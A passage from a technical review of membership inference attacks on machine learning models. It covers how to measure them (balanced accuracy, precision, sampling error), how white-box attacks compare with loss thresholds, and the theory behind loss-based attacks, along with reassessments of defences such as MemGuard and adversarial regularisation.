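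Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on members and the accuracy on non-members, removes the distortion caused by unequal group sizes. An unlearning test needs the same correction if, for example, it compares a forget set of 5,000 examples with a test set of 10,000.

Balanced accuracy still does not tell an attacker how far to trust the answer "member". That depends on precision, which in turn depends on the share p of members among the examples the attacker might test:

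precision = p × true-positive rate / (p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate).

The attack from the start of this section has a true-positive rate of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 50 percent. If half the candidates are members, 62 percent of its positive predictions are right, but if one in ten is a member, only 15 percent are. Rezaei and Liu showed the same effect by changing the mix of examples given to their ResNet attack. Its precision fell from 87 percent with five members per non-member to 58 percent with equal numbers and 21 percent with five non-members per member, while its true-positive and false-positive rates hardly changed.

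In their critical review, Jebreel and colleagues assume that 10 percent of candidates are members and call an attack reliable if its precision is at least 95 percent. Only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset met that standard. On CIFAR-100, Yeom and colleagues' loss threshold attack has a true-positive rate of about 99 percent and a false-positive rate of about 14 percent, which gives a balanced accuracy of 92 percent. If one in ten candidates were a member, its precision would be about 44 percent, so most of the candidates it labeled as members would be non-members.

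Many of the highest scores also come from models too inaccurate to deploy. The CIFAR-100 model that Shokri and colleagues attacked with 97 percent precision classified only about 20 percent of test images correctly, while the best models now exceed 96 percent. Jebreel and colleagues could find the target model's test accuracy for 50 combinations, and only 12 of those involved a model within 5 percent of the best available.

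Their standard is strict, and the 10 percent assumption will not suit every case. An attacker who already suspects that someone took part in a study starts from a higher probability. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues accept that even a moderately precise attack may point to people worth investigating further. For a developer measuring how much a model reveals, the two error rates are more informative than precision, because precision depends on p, which is set by the attacker's situation and not by the model.

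### Small samples

Measured accuracy also varies by chance. If a model reveals nothing about membership, each guess has an even chance of being right, and the standard error of the accuracy over n guesses is √(0.25/n). With 500 members and 500 non-members, this is 1.6 percentage points, so the score falls within about 3 points of 50 percent in 95 percent of tests. A result of 53 percent is therefore consistent with no leak. With 10,000 examples in each group, the range narrows to within about 0.7 points of 50 percent.

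That calculation assumes a threshold fixed in advance, and the range is wider for one chosen on the same examples. Sablayrolles and colleagues use a standard result for the gap between cumulative distributions that samples of n and m examples from the same source will exceed with probability α:

√(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m)/(nm)).

For 500 examples in each group and α of 5 percent, the gap is 8.6 percentage points, which corresponds to an attack accuracy of 54.3 percent. The best threshold would score about 52 percent on average even if both groups had the same underlying distribution of confidence. With 10,000 examples in each group, the 54.3 percent limit falls to about 51 percent.

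An attack that is barely better than guessing on any single image can still give strong evidence about a large group of images. Sablayrolles and colleagues wanted to catch developers who inflate their results by training on ImageNet's validation images, which are meant only for evaluation. They added some of these images to the training data of two networks, then compared the networks' confidence on the validation and test sets. The comparison clearly detected the leak when they had added 10 of the 50 validation images in each class, but not when they had added 5 or fewer.

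The members and non-members also have to come from the same source. In the same study, 10 to 20 images were enough to tell ImageNet training images from a general collection of photographs, but telling them from ImageNet validation images took about 500. If an evaluator draws the non-members from a different kind of data, the attack accuracy will mostly reflect the difference between the two kinds of data.

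Researchers commonly train many shadow models on random portions of one fixed dataset. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that reusing data this way inflates estimates of how vulnerable the training data is.

### What an average hides

Very different attacks can have the same accuracy. Each of these three scores 65 percent on equal groups:

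| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision if 50% are members | Precision if 10% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 50% | 62% | 15% |
| 100% | 70% | 59% | 14% |

The attack in the top row misses most members, but everyone it identifies as a member was in the training data. The attack in the bottom row never labels a member a non-member, so it is better for showing that someone's data was not used. A global confidence threshold tends to resemble the lower rows, because models are also very confident about many easy non-members. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 models of Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, such a threshold did no better than guessing once they limited the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent.

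Pooling examples can also make an attack seem better at telling members from non-members than it is. Rezaei and Liu attacked a CIFAR-100 network that was 92 percent accurate on training images and 44 percent accurate on test images. The attack's balanced accuracy was 74 percent over all images, but only 55 percent among the images the network classified correctly and 55 percent among those it misclassified. The overall figure is higher because the network classified most members correctly and most non-members incorrectly. Much of the attack's success therefore depended on whether the network classified an image correctly, and the attack could do little to tell a member from a non-member when the network had classified both correctly.

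Accuracy is an average, so an attack that scores near 50 percent can still seriously expose a few people. Suppose an attack identifies 1 percent of members with certainty and calls everyone else a non-member. Its accuracy is 50.5 percent, which a test on 500 examples per group could not distinguish from guessing. In a training set of 50,000 people, the attack would expose 500.

Measuring the risk for each example avoids this problem. *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024) defines the leakage of one record as the advantage of the best possible attack on it. This equals the total variation distance between the output distributions of training with and without the record, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of outcomes. Song and Mittal take the more practical approach of estimating the probability that each record is a member. They found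 that this "privacy risk score" varied widely among the training records of a single model.

False positives can be spread just as unevenly across people. Jälkö and colleagues point out that a false-positive rate calculated from everyone's scores together may not hold for each person. For example, an overall rate of 1 percent could mean a rate of 50 percent for one non-member in fifty and zero for the rest.

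## White-box attack classifiers and how the threshold compares

An attacker who has a model's parameters can compute much more about an example than the model's confidence on it. Nasr and colleagues built an attack classifier that uses this extra information. *Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis* (2026) still uses it as the worst-case attack when testing how much a model trained on synthetic data reveals.

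### An attack on activations and gradients

To test an example, the attacker runs it through the target model and records the activations of every hidden layer, the class probabilities and the loss. The attacker then runs a backward pass, as in training, to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each parameter. The attack classifier receives all of this along with the correct label, written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other.

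The attack classifier is a neural network with two stages. The first stage processes each kind of input in its own small network. Fully connected networks with one hidden layer process the activations, probabilities, label and loss, while convolutional networks process the gradients of each layer and detect patterns among the gradients of the same unit. The second stage joins the results and reduces them to a single number, the estimated probability that the example is a member. Processing the layers separately keeps the attack network small, so it needs less training data.

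The attacker trains this network on examples whose membership is already known. If h is the network's output, training minimises (h − 1)² on members and h² on non-members. For CIFAR-100, Purchase100 and Texas100, the attacker knew half of the target's own training set. For CIFAR-100, that was 25,000 of the 50,000 images, and the attacker also knew 5,000 non-members. The attack can work with fewer examples. When the attacker knew only 10,000 members and 2,000 non-members, accuracy against one CIFAR-100 model fell from 75.1 to 73.2 percent.

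Few outside attackers would know thousands of members, though someone evaluating an unlearning method usually does.

### Why gradients helped and activations did not

Nasr and colleagues compared three versions of the attack: one that used only the model's output, one that also used the hidden activations, and one that used gradients. For CIFAR-100, they used publicly available networks that others had trained.

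| Target model | Output only | With activations | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 74.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 67.7% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Texas100 | 63.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Purchase100 | 67.6% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

Activations added at most 0.4 percentage points. The early layers of a network detect simple features, such as edges in an image, that are much the same in members and non-members. Later layers contain information about the training set, but Nasr and colleagues found that roughly the same information reaches the output.

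Gradients are different because training acts on them directly. Each update moves the parameters to reduce the loss on the training data, which pushes the gradient on those examples towards zero but does not push the gradient on non-members in the same way. On Purchase100, the size of the last layer's gradient fell steadily over training for members but not for non-members. The gradient also has one component for each parameter, and the DenseNet has 25.6 million parameters, or about 500 for every training image. Nasr and colleagues argue that a vector this large cannot generalise from so few examples, even when the model's predictions do.

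Results for the ResNet and the DenseNet support this argument. Their gaps between training and test accuracy are similar, at 16 and 18 percentage points, but the gradient attack was 64.3 percent accurate on the ResNet and 74.3 percent accurate on the DenseNet. The sizes of members' and non-members' gradients overlapped more in the ResNet, which has only 1.7 million parameters.

However, gradients and confidence are closely related. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the last layer's weights is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, multiplied by the activations entering that layer. If the confidence in the correct label is exactly 1, that difference is zero and so is every gradient in the network. Much of the information in a small gradient is therefore already available from a high confidence. On AlexNet, the last layer's gradient alone gave an attack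 accuracy of 75.10 percent, and adding every other gradient and activation raised it only to 75.18 percent.

### The threshold against the white-box attack

The gains in the table are measured against another trained classifier that is given only the output. If that classifier used the output poorly, the gains would overstate the value of the gradients. Song and Mittal checked for this by running simple rules on the same kinds of model and comparing the results with Nasr and colleagues' published figures.

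| Dataset | Trained classifier, black-box | Trained classifier, white-box | Confidence threshold | White-box lead over threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 67.6% | 73.4% | 67.1% | 6.3 points |
| Texas100 | 63.0% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 0.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 74.3% | 73.7% | 0.6 points |

The CIFAR-100 model is the public DenseNet. The other two are fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 1,024, 512, 256 and 128 units, one trained on 19,732 shopping records and the other on 10,000 hospital records.

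On the DenseNet, the threshold was six points more accurate than the trained black-box classifier, even though it used only one class probability and the classifier had all of them. The confidence alone therefore gave nearly all of the improvement that Nasr and colleagues got from gradients. The white-box attack's remaining lead of 0.6 points is about what chance could produce, since its accuracy was measured on 10,000 guesses and has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points. These comparisons use the black-box accuracy of 67.7 percent from Nasr and colleagues' results table. Their introduction gives 54.5 percent, which makes the improvement from gradients look three times as large.

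The threshold attack's result on Texas100 depends on using a separate threshold for each class. A single threshold was 64.7 percent accurate, 3.6 points below the white-box attack.

The attackers also had different knowledge, since Song and Mittal set their thresholds with a shadow model, whereas the white-box classifier learned from half of the target's real training set. Nasr and colleagues also trained a white-box attack on a single shadow model, and its accuracy was 68.2 percent on Purchase100, 65.3 percent on Texas100 and 64.2 percent on the DenseNet. With roughly equal knowledge, the threshold attack was more accurate on two of the three models, including the DenseNet, where it led by 9.5 points. That lead needs some caution because CIFAR-100 has only 60,000 images, and Nasr and colleagues' shadow model had to share some with the target.

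Purchase100 is a real exception. The black-box classifier and the threshold agree closely there, so a badly trained classifier cannot explain the white-box lead. Extra knowledge of the training set doesn't fully explain it either. Nasr and colleagues also built a version of their attack that uses a pool of records without knowing which are members. It compresses each record's loss, confidence, entropy and gradient size into one number, then divides the records into two clusters and labels the cluster with smaller gradients as members. This version was 71.0 percent accurate on Purchase100, about four points more accurate than the threshold. It was 66.3 percent accurate on Texas100 and 71.2 percent accurate on the DenseNet, less accurate than the threshold in both cases.

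The threshold's advantage over guessing was 73 percent of the white-box attack's on Purchase100 and about 97 percent on the other two datasets. An evaluator who used only the threshold would have missed over a quarter of the measurable leakage from the Purchase100 model.

### Two defences that had seemed to work

Weak attack classifiers had also made two defences look better than they were. The first, adversarial regularisation, trains the model and an attack classifier in alternation. The attack classifier learns to separate training examples from validation examples, and the model then minimises

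loss + λ × ln(attack classifier's estimate of membership),

where λ sets how much weight privacy receives. The second defence, MemGuard, chooses the smallest noise that makes the defender's own attack classifier return 0.5, its point of complete uncertainty, without changing the predicted label.

The developers of both defences tested them with trained classifiers and reported attack accuracies close to 50 percent. Song and Mittal repeated the tests with their simple rules. For each model, the table gives the best result from the correctness, confidence, entropy and modified entropy rules.

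| Defence and dataset | Trained classifier, no defence | Trained classifier, defended | Best simple rule, no defence | Best simple rule, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularisation, Purchase100 | 67.6% | 51.6% | 67.1% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial regularisation, Texas100 | 63.0% | 51.0% | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| MemGuard, Location30 | 81.1% | 50.1% | 78.1% | 69.1% |
| MemGuard, Texas100 | 74.0% | 50.3% | 79.4% | 74.2% |

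Both defences reduce the leakage by 5 to 9 points, but the attacks still do better than guessing. Adversarial regularisation also lowered the model's test accuracy from 80.9 to 76.6 percent on Purchase100 and from 52.3 to 46.4 percent on Texas100, and it made a few members easier to identify. Song and Mittal could pick out 0.2 percent of the members of the defended Purchase100 model with 83.3 percent precision, while no members stood out as clearly on the undefended model.

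The main problem with the MemGuard tests was that the attackers did not adapt to the defence. MemGuard's developers used six attack classifiers, four of which took no account of the noise. The fifth rounded the probabilities to one decimal place, which helps only when the noise is small. The sixth used adversarial training to resist noise, but classifiers trained that way often fail on new examples. Unlike Song and Mittal's attacker, none of these attackers knew how MemGuard generated its noise.

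The attacker's ignorance of the defence is less likely to explain the results for adversarial regularisation, because the attacker could train on known members of the defended model's training set. Song and Mittal suggest that the attack classifier was poorly tuned, for example with an unsuitable learning rate or number of hidden layers, and a threshold rule doesn't have these settings.

On the four defended models, the correctness rule was 58.1, 55.1, 68.7 and 74.2 percent accurate, while the trained classifiers scored 50 to 52 percent. The classifiers received the class probabilities and the correct label, which is everything the correctness rule needs, so a competent classifier should have done at least as well. Their low scores were therefore due to poor learning and are not evidence that the models revealed little.

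Anyone can apply the same check to a published result, since the correctness rule's score can be calculated from the model's training and test accuracy. An attack that has the probabilities and labels but scores lower than the correctness rule is weak. The check matters in unlearning, where an attack score near 50 percent is often the evidence for success. However, it cannot detect every weak attack. On the DenseNet, the correctness rule was only 58.5 percent accurate, so the trained black-box classifier would have passed with 67.7 percent, even though its advantage over guessing was about a quarter smaller than the threshold's.

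Trained classifiers are sometimes more accurate than the simple rules. On the undefended Location30 model, one was 81.1 percent accurate, three points better than the best simple rule. The confidence rule was slightly more accurate than the trained classifier on two other image datasets, at 72.6 percent against 70.5 percent on slides of colorectal cancer tissue and 63.7 percent against 63.1 percent on photographs of cars. Song and Mittal therefore recommend running the simple rules alongside trained classifiers.

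### Leino and Fredrikson's calibrated attack

Leino and Fredrikson (2019), in *Stolen Memories*, present a white-box attack that needs no known members. It builds on their observation that a model can overfit in how it uses features even when its answers look normal. In one of their examples, a face recognition model was trained on a photograph of Tony Blair with a distinctive pink background. The model relied mainly on Blair's face in three test photographs of him, but on the background in the training photograph. That reliance on the background would be evidence of membership even if all the predictions were correct and confident.

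For a model with a single layer, the attacker trains several proxy models on other data of the same kind, using the same training procedure, and averages them. If w_j is the target's weight on feature j for the correct class, v_j is the proxies' average weight and x_j is the feature's value, the estimated probability of membership is

s( Σ (w_j − v_j) x_j + b ),

where b is the difference between the models' constant terms and s is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. A feature counts heavily if the target relies on it more than models trained on other samples do. Leino and Fredrikson proved that, for independent, normally distributed features with equal variances in the training set and the population, this formula approximates the best possible attack.

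A hidden unit in one deep network has no particular relation to the unit at the same position in another, so what an attack classifier learns from a shadow model's hidden units does not apply to the target. This is why Nasr and colleagues needed known members, and it probably explains the poor results of their white-box attack when they trained it on a shadow model. Leino and Fredrikson instead keep the target's own lower layers and retrain only the part above them, so that the target and the proxy use the same features. They approximate that upper part with a linear model around each example, repeat the procedure for every layer, and train another model to combine the results.

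The white-box attack has two versions, both tested on nine datasets. The first subtracts the weights, and the second learns how best to compare them. On CIFAR-100, the second version was 87.2 percent accurate, compared with 84.7 percent for a black-box classifier trained on shadow models and 83.1 percent for the correctness rule. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 70.9, 68.4 and 66.6 percent. The clearest gain was on MNIST, where the model's training accuracy was only 1.1 points above its test accuracy. The first version was 57.5 percent accurate there, compared with 50.6 percent for both black-box attacks.

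Leino and Fredrikson care more about precision than accuracy, since confidently identifying even one person is a breach of privacy. To calibrate the attack, they score held-out examples, which they treat as non-members, and set a threshold for each class that only 10 or 1 percent of those examples exceed. This raised precision above 75 percent on all the convolutional image models, including the MNIST model. The same procedure sometimes lowered the precision of the black-box classifier, whose scores were a poor guide to membership.

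These results do not show that the white-box attack beats a confidence threshold, because Leino and Fredrikson did not test one. Their black-box baselines were the correctness rule and a trained classifier of the kind that performed badly in Song and Mittal's tests. They argue that the class probabilities contain little beyond whether the prediction is right. That may be true of their heavily overfitted models, such as the CIFAR-100 model, which was 97.7 percent accurate on training images and 31.2 percent on test images. On Song and Mittal's DenseNet, however, the confidence attack was 15 points more accurate than the correctness rule. The MNIST result is stronger evidence for the white-box attack, because Yeom and colleagues' loss threshold had a precision of 50.5 percent on that dataset, although they used a lenient cut-off and a different model.

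### Newer attacks and models

A white-box attack again did better on Purchase100 in a later comparison. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, tested an attack that estimates how far adding a record to the training set would move the parameters, and whether that movement aligns with the influence of the other records. Its AUC was 70.3 percent, compared with 53.1 percent for a threshold on the loss. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the attack identified 13.7 percent of members, while the threshold identified about 1 percent, which is no better than guessing.

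This attacker has to know every other record in the training set, and the attack becomes much weaker without that knowledge. Suri and colleagues gave a black-box attack the same information, on a smaller version of the dataset, to separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of access to the model. The white-box attack still had the higher AUC, at 79.1 percent against 73.7 percent. The models were very small, with 32 hidden units, because the calculation takes much more compute as the number of parameters grows. The advantage over the threshold was smaller on images, at 59.4 percent against 50.7 percent on Fashion-MNIST. Suri and colleagues do not explain why shopping records and images differ.

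Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, compare attacks on larger image models. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 25,000 images each and attacked them with a global loss threshold, the size of the gradient, and a new white-box attack. They could not test the attacks of Nasr and colleagues or Leino and Fredrikson because the code was unavailable. The new attack relies on a theoretical result that training tends to produce parameters close to a weighted sum of gradients from the training examples. The attacker takes a large pool of candidates, finds the weights on their gradients that best reconstruct the model's parameters, and treats candidates with large weights as members.

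| Attack | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CIFAR-100 | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 76% | 89% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Gradient size | 81% | 93% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| ImpMIA | 81% | 95% | 2.76% | 14.86% |

The last two columns give the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent. The threshold's AUC is four to six points below that of the white-box attacks, so the older finding that it comes close roughly holds. At very low false-positive rates, however, it identifies almost no members. Gradient size does little better, which suggests that access to the parameters helps much less than a good method for using them.

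The AUC figures probably overstate how well all three attacks detect membership, because the pool contained 50,000 images from other collections and an attack can score well partly by distinguishing one collection from another. ImpMIA also works best when the pool includes most of the training set. When the pool covered only a tenth of it, ImpMIA's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to 75 percent, just below the threshold's 76 percent. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, however, ImpMIA still found about eight times as many members as the threshold did.

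Even at low false-positive rates, black-box attacks sometimes found more members than white-box ones. Golbari and colleagues compared the two on CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent. When the attacker knew how the target had been trained and what the pool contained, a black-box attack that fits a score to each example using 256 shadow models found 7.59 percent of members, while the white-box attack ImpMIA found 3.67 percent. Without that knowledge, the black-box attack found 2.27 percent and ImpMIA found 5.32 percent.

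For language models, *AttenMIA* (2026) reports that an attack on attention patterns, which record how strongly a model connects different parts of a text, significantly outperforms attacks based on output confidence. Jebreel and colleagues nevertheless exclude white-box attacks from their 2026 review because, they argue, real attackers seldom have the model's parameters and black-box attacks are nearly as effective. They base the second point on the theoretical claim that the best possible attack depends mainly on the loss, which Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues derived in *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) under certain assumptions about training.

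## Why the loss can be enough: the theory and its limits

A loss threshold came within a point of the white-box classifier on two of Song and Mittal's three benchmarks. In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this can happen. If the randomness of training takes a particular form, a model's loss on an example contains everything the parameters reveal about that example's membership. However, the best cut-off for the loss differs between examples.

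### From the parameters to a single loss

Training is partly random, and Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that the probability of its ending with parameters θ falls exponentially as the total training loss rises:

probability of θ ∝ exp(−total training loss at θ / T).

The temperature T sets how random training is. When T is close to zero, training almost always ends at the parameters with the lowest loss, while a higher T makes other parameters more likely.

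Take one example z, such as a labelled photograph, and suppose the attacker knows all the other training examples. Let R(θ) be the total loss on those other examples and ℓ(θ) the loss on z. There are two cases:

- If z was not a member, the probability of θ is exp(−R(θ)/T) / A, where A is the sum of exp(−R/T) over all possible parameters.
- If z was a member, the total loss has one more term, so the probability is exp(−R(θ)/T) × exp(−ℓ(θ)/T) / B, where B is the matching sum with that term included.

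By Bayes' rule, the odds that z was a member equal the odds before seeing the model, multiplied by the second probability and divided by the first. The factor exp(−R(θ)/T) appears in both, so it cancels:

odds of membership = prior odds × exp(−ℓ(θ)/T) × A/B.

A and B are sums over all possible parameters, so they do not depend on which parameters training produced. The odds therefore depend on the trained parameters θ only through ℓ(θ), and computing gradients or activations from θ as well will not change them.

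The ratio B/A is the average of exp(−ℓ/T) over models trained without z. Writing c(z) for −T ln(B/A) gives

odds of membership = prior odds × exp((c(z) − ℓ(θ))/T).

The cut-off c(z) is a kind of average of the losses on z across models trained without it, weighted towards the lowest losses. In unlearning, such models are the retrained models for a forget set containing only z. The odds that z was in the training data go up if the model's loss on z is below c(z) and down if it is above.

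The formula is simplest when T is 1 and the loss is cross-entropy, because exp(−ℓ) is then the confidence. The new odds of membership equal the prior odds times the model's confidence on z, divided by the average confidence among models trained without z. If the model's confidence is 0.70 and the average is 0.35, the odds double, and a prior probability of 50 percent rises to 67 percent. At a lower temperature, the same difference is stronger evidence. If T were 0.1 and every model trained without z had a confidence of 0.35, the odds would rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A higher temperature, which means more randomness in training, therefore protects members better. Differential privacy limits the same ratio of probabilities directly, and Sablayrolles and colleagues show that it keeps the probability of membership from rising by more than ε/4. With ε at 0.1, a prior of 50 percent could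 rise to at most 52.5 percent.

An attacker who does not know the other training examples has to average the result over the possible sets of them. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* makes explicit that this average should take the trained model into account, since the model also contains evidence about which other examples were members. Under the exponential assumption, that evidence comes only from the model's losses on those other examples. Black-box access is therefore still enough, but the attacker may need to query more than one example.

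### Why one threshold is not enough

Under these assumptions, the best attack compares the loss on each example with a cut-off specific to that example, and white-box access does not improve it. A global threshold only approximates this attack, because it does not account for how c(z) differs between examples.

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.99 on an easy photograph it never trained on, and 0.70 on a hard one from its training set. The losses are about 0.01 and 0.36. No global confidence threshold can classify both correctly, because the non-member has the higher confidence. A threshold of 0.90 gets both wrong, while one low enough to label both as members, or high enough to label neither, gets one wrong. A separate threshold for each photograph can get both right. If models trained without these photographs typically have confidences of 0.995 on the easy one and 0.35 on the hard one,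 then 0.99 is slightly low for a non-member and 0.70 is high.

Sablayrolles and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that estimates the average of normally distributed points. The loss on a point is half its squared distance from the estimate, and c(z) depends on how far the point lies from the true average. For an estimate based on 100 points with 2,000 coordinates each, members have an average loss of about 990 and non-members about 1,010. The losses in each group have a standard deviation of about 32 because some points lie further from the average than others, so the best global cut-off is right only about 62 percent of the time. Subtracting c(z) from each loss reduces the standard deviation to about 4.5 and keeps the gap of 20, which raises the accuracy to about 99 percent.

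### Approximations and their accuracy

Calculating c(z) exactly would require averaging over every model that training could have produced, so Sablayrolles and colleagues tried three approximations. The crudest is the global threshold attack, which uses the same cut-off for every example. Another trains shadow models on random halves of the data. For each example, it then finds the cut-off that best separates the losses of models trained on that example from the losses of models trained without it.

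They tested both on a small convolutional network trained on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. Of the 30 shadow models, about half had trained on any given image. The global threshold was 77.1 percent accurate and the per-example thresholds were 77.6 percent accurate. For comparison, they cite earlier results of 69.4 percent for the correctness rule and 73.9 percent for an attack classifier trained on shadow models.

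The half-point gain is much smaller than the gain in the example with normally distributed points. Sablayrolles and colleagues suggest that training images vary so much that c(z) is hard to estimate. The cut-offs they estimated were also clustered tightly around one value, so using them changed few decisions. The small gain therefore reflects how they estimated c(z) as well as the value of per-example thresholds. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* directly computes the formula's average of exp(−ℓ) over shadow models, and the resulting attack matches or outperforms leading attacks that also score each example separately. It does so using only losses, which supports the 2019 theory. The paper also reports that the 2019 approximations do worse than those leading attacks.

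The remaining approximation applies to simple models with a single best set of parameters. The attacker trains a comparison model on separate data, then checks whether the target's parameters differ from the comparison model's in the direction that a training step on z would move them. On a linear classifier that separates trucks from boats, with 400 images split equally between members and non-members, this attack was 57.0 percent accurate, compared with 54.4 percent for the global threshold and 52.1 percent for the correctness rule. With 6,000 images, the accuracies fell to 51.8, 51.0 and 50.7 percent.

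This attack uses the parameters, but its score is approximately the comparison model's loss on z minus the target's loss on z. The comparison model in effect provides a separate cut-off for each example, so the attack's success does not contradict the theory. The method does not work for neural networks, because their parameters cannot be compared directly.

For ImageNet, Sablayrolles and colleagues used only the global threshold. They trained two large networks on half of the 1.2 million images, with different amounts of random flipping and cropping.

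| Network | Alteration of training images | Correctness rule | Global loss threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | None | 76.3% | 90.4% |
| ResNet-101 | Flips and small crops | 69.5% | 77.4% |
| ResNet-101 | Flips and larger crops | 65.4% | 68.0% |
| VGG-16 | None | 77.4% | 90.8% |
| VGG-16 | Flips and small crops | 71.3% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16 | Flips and larger crops | 63.8% | 64.3% |

The threshold's lead over the correctness rule shrinks from about 14 points to 3 or less as the alterations get stronger. A global threshold's accuracy therefore depends on how the developer trained the model, and the theory does not guarantee that it will be high.

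### Does ordinary training fit the assumption?

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics is a training method designed to produce the exponential distribution. It adds carefully scaled random noise to every step and gradually shrinks the steps towards zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent does neither. Its randomness comes from which examples are in each batch, and it takes a limited number of fairly large steps.

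The noise from batches is usually stronger in some directions than in others. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) cites a result by Chaudhari and Soatto that the exponent equals the training loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) shows that the long-run distribution resembles the exponential one, with the step size as the temperature. But the exponent depends on the noise as well as the loss, and the most probable parameters are not always those with the lowest loss.

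*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) appeared when no general formula for the distribution was known, but it describes a special case in which the noise depends only on the value of the training loss. The probability of θ is then proportional to a power of that loss. R(θ) would no longer cancel, and the odds would depend on how ℓ(θ) compares with the loss on the other examples. The attacker would need those losses too, but still not the parameters. So even if the exponential assumption fails, white-box access helps only if the distribution depends on something that the losses do not reveal.

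### Suri, Zhang and Evans's objection

Suri and colleagues argue that this is the case for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They model the end of training, when the parameters fluctuate around a minimum of the loss. Adding z to the training data moves that minimum slightly. If the model's parameters are closer to the minimum with z than to the one without it, that is evidence that z was a member. The loss on z alone does not give these distances.

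Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, their score for membership is

ℓ(θ)/(1 + μ) − (1/η) × (‖u‖²/n + 2 u·v),

where n is the number of training examples, η is the step size and μ is the momentum, the fraction of each step that carries over to the next. The vector v runs from the minimum without z to the model's parameters, and u/n runs from the minimum with z to the minimum without it. The expression in the second pair of brackets is n times the difference between the model's squared distances from the two minima. Calculating u and v requires gradients and the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves in each direction, so the attacker must have the parameters.

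Suri and colleagues argue that a low loss still indicates membership, even though the score appears to count a high loss as evidence for it. They reason that the distance terms usually rise with the loss and outweigh it, but they acknowledge that this step is not rigorous.

Their conclusion that black-box access is insufficient also depends on assumptions. The loss must be roughly quadratic near the minimum, and training must have settled there. Removing z must not change the curvature or the lowest achievable loss. They expect this to hold unless z is an outlier. The derivation also assumes that individual losses are close to the average and that the lowest loss is not zero. Large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly may not meet these conditions.

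### Tests of the objection

In Suri and colleagues' experiments, the white-box attack performs much better than a global loss threshold. This does not settle the question, because a global threshold is not optimal under the 2019 theory. The likelihood-ratio attack, a black-box method that uses shadow models to score each example, is a fairer comparison. The table gives the AUC for each attack.

| Dataset and model | Global loss threshold | Likelihood-ratio attack | White-box attack |
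|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100, two layers | 53.1% | 64.4% | 70.3% |
| Purchase100 with less data, two layers | 58.9% | 74.3% | 79.1% |
| Purchase100 with less data, four layers | 66.6% | 84.3% | 69.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two layers | 50.7% | 57.8% | 59.4% |
| MNIST, odd or even digits, linear model | 50.0% | 56.8% | 54.2% |

The white-box attack clearly did better on the two-layer Purchase100 models. The difference on Fashion-MNIST was within the reported variation. The likelihood-ratio attack did better on MNIST, even though Suri and colleagues chose a linear model there because it should fit their quadratic assumption well. On the four-layer model, adjusting a constant that stabilises the Hessian calculation raised the white-box attack's AUC to 76.8 percent, still below the black-box result. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the adjusted attack found 12.1 percent of members,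 compared with 9.1 percent for the likelihood-ratio attack.

On the smaller Purchase100 dataset, an attack using the terms that need the parameters reached an AUC of 77.9 percent without the loss, and adding the loss raised it only to 79.1 percent. The AUC fell to 73.3 percent when the attacker knew a random 90 percent of the other training examples, and to 57.7 percent when the attacker knew 20 percent, which is slightly below the global threshold's AUC.

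Suri and colleagues tested two black-box attacks with full knowledge of the other examples, which scored 73.7 and 63.3 percent. The standard likelihood-ratio attack scored 76.7 percent on the same test without that knowledge. More information cannot hurt an attacker who uses it well, so the lower scores show that these two attacks used it badly. They do not establish the limit of black-box access, and Suri and colleagues accept that the gap between the best white-box and best black-box attacks remains unknown.

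Better evidence that the parameters contain different information comes from comparing the white-box and likelihood-ratio attacks. At a false-positive rate of about 30 percent, each attack found about 65 percent of members, but the two gave the same answer on only 44 percent of members. Two unrelated attacks with those success rates would agree on about 54 percent. The white-box attack therefore found many members that the likelihood-ratio attack missed.

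Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, independently tested the same white-box attack. They retrained only the last layer of a large pretrained image model. On CIFAR-10, with 128 images per class and a false-positive rate of 10 percent, the likelihood-ratio attack found 33 percent of members and the white-box attack found 12 percent. On PatchCamelyon, a two-class set of pathology images, the white-box attack did better once the training set was large. With 65,536 images per class, it found 14 percent of members, while the likelihood-ratio attack found 10 percent, no better than guessing. They recommend using both kinds of attack, but note that the white-box attacker knew all the other training records, so its advantage may not come from the parameters alone.

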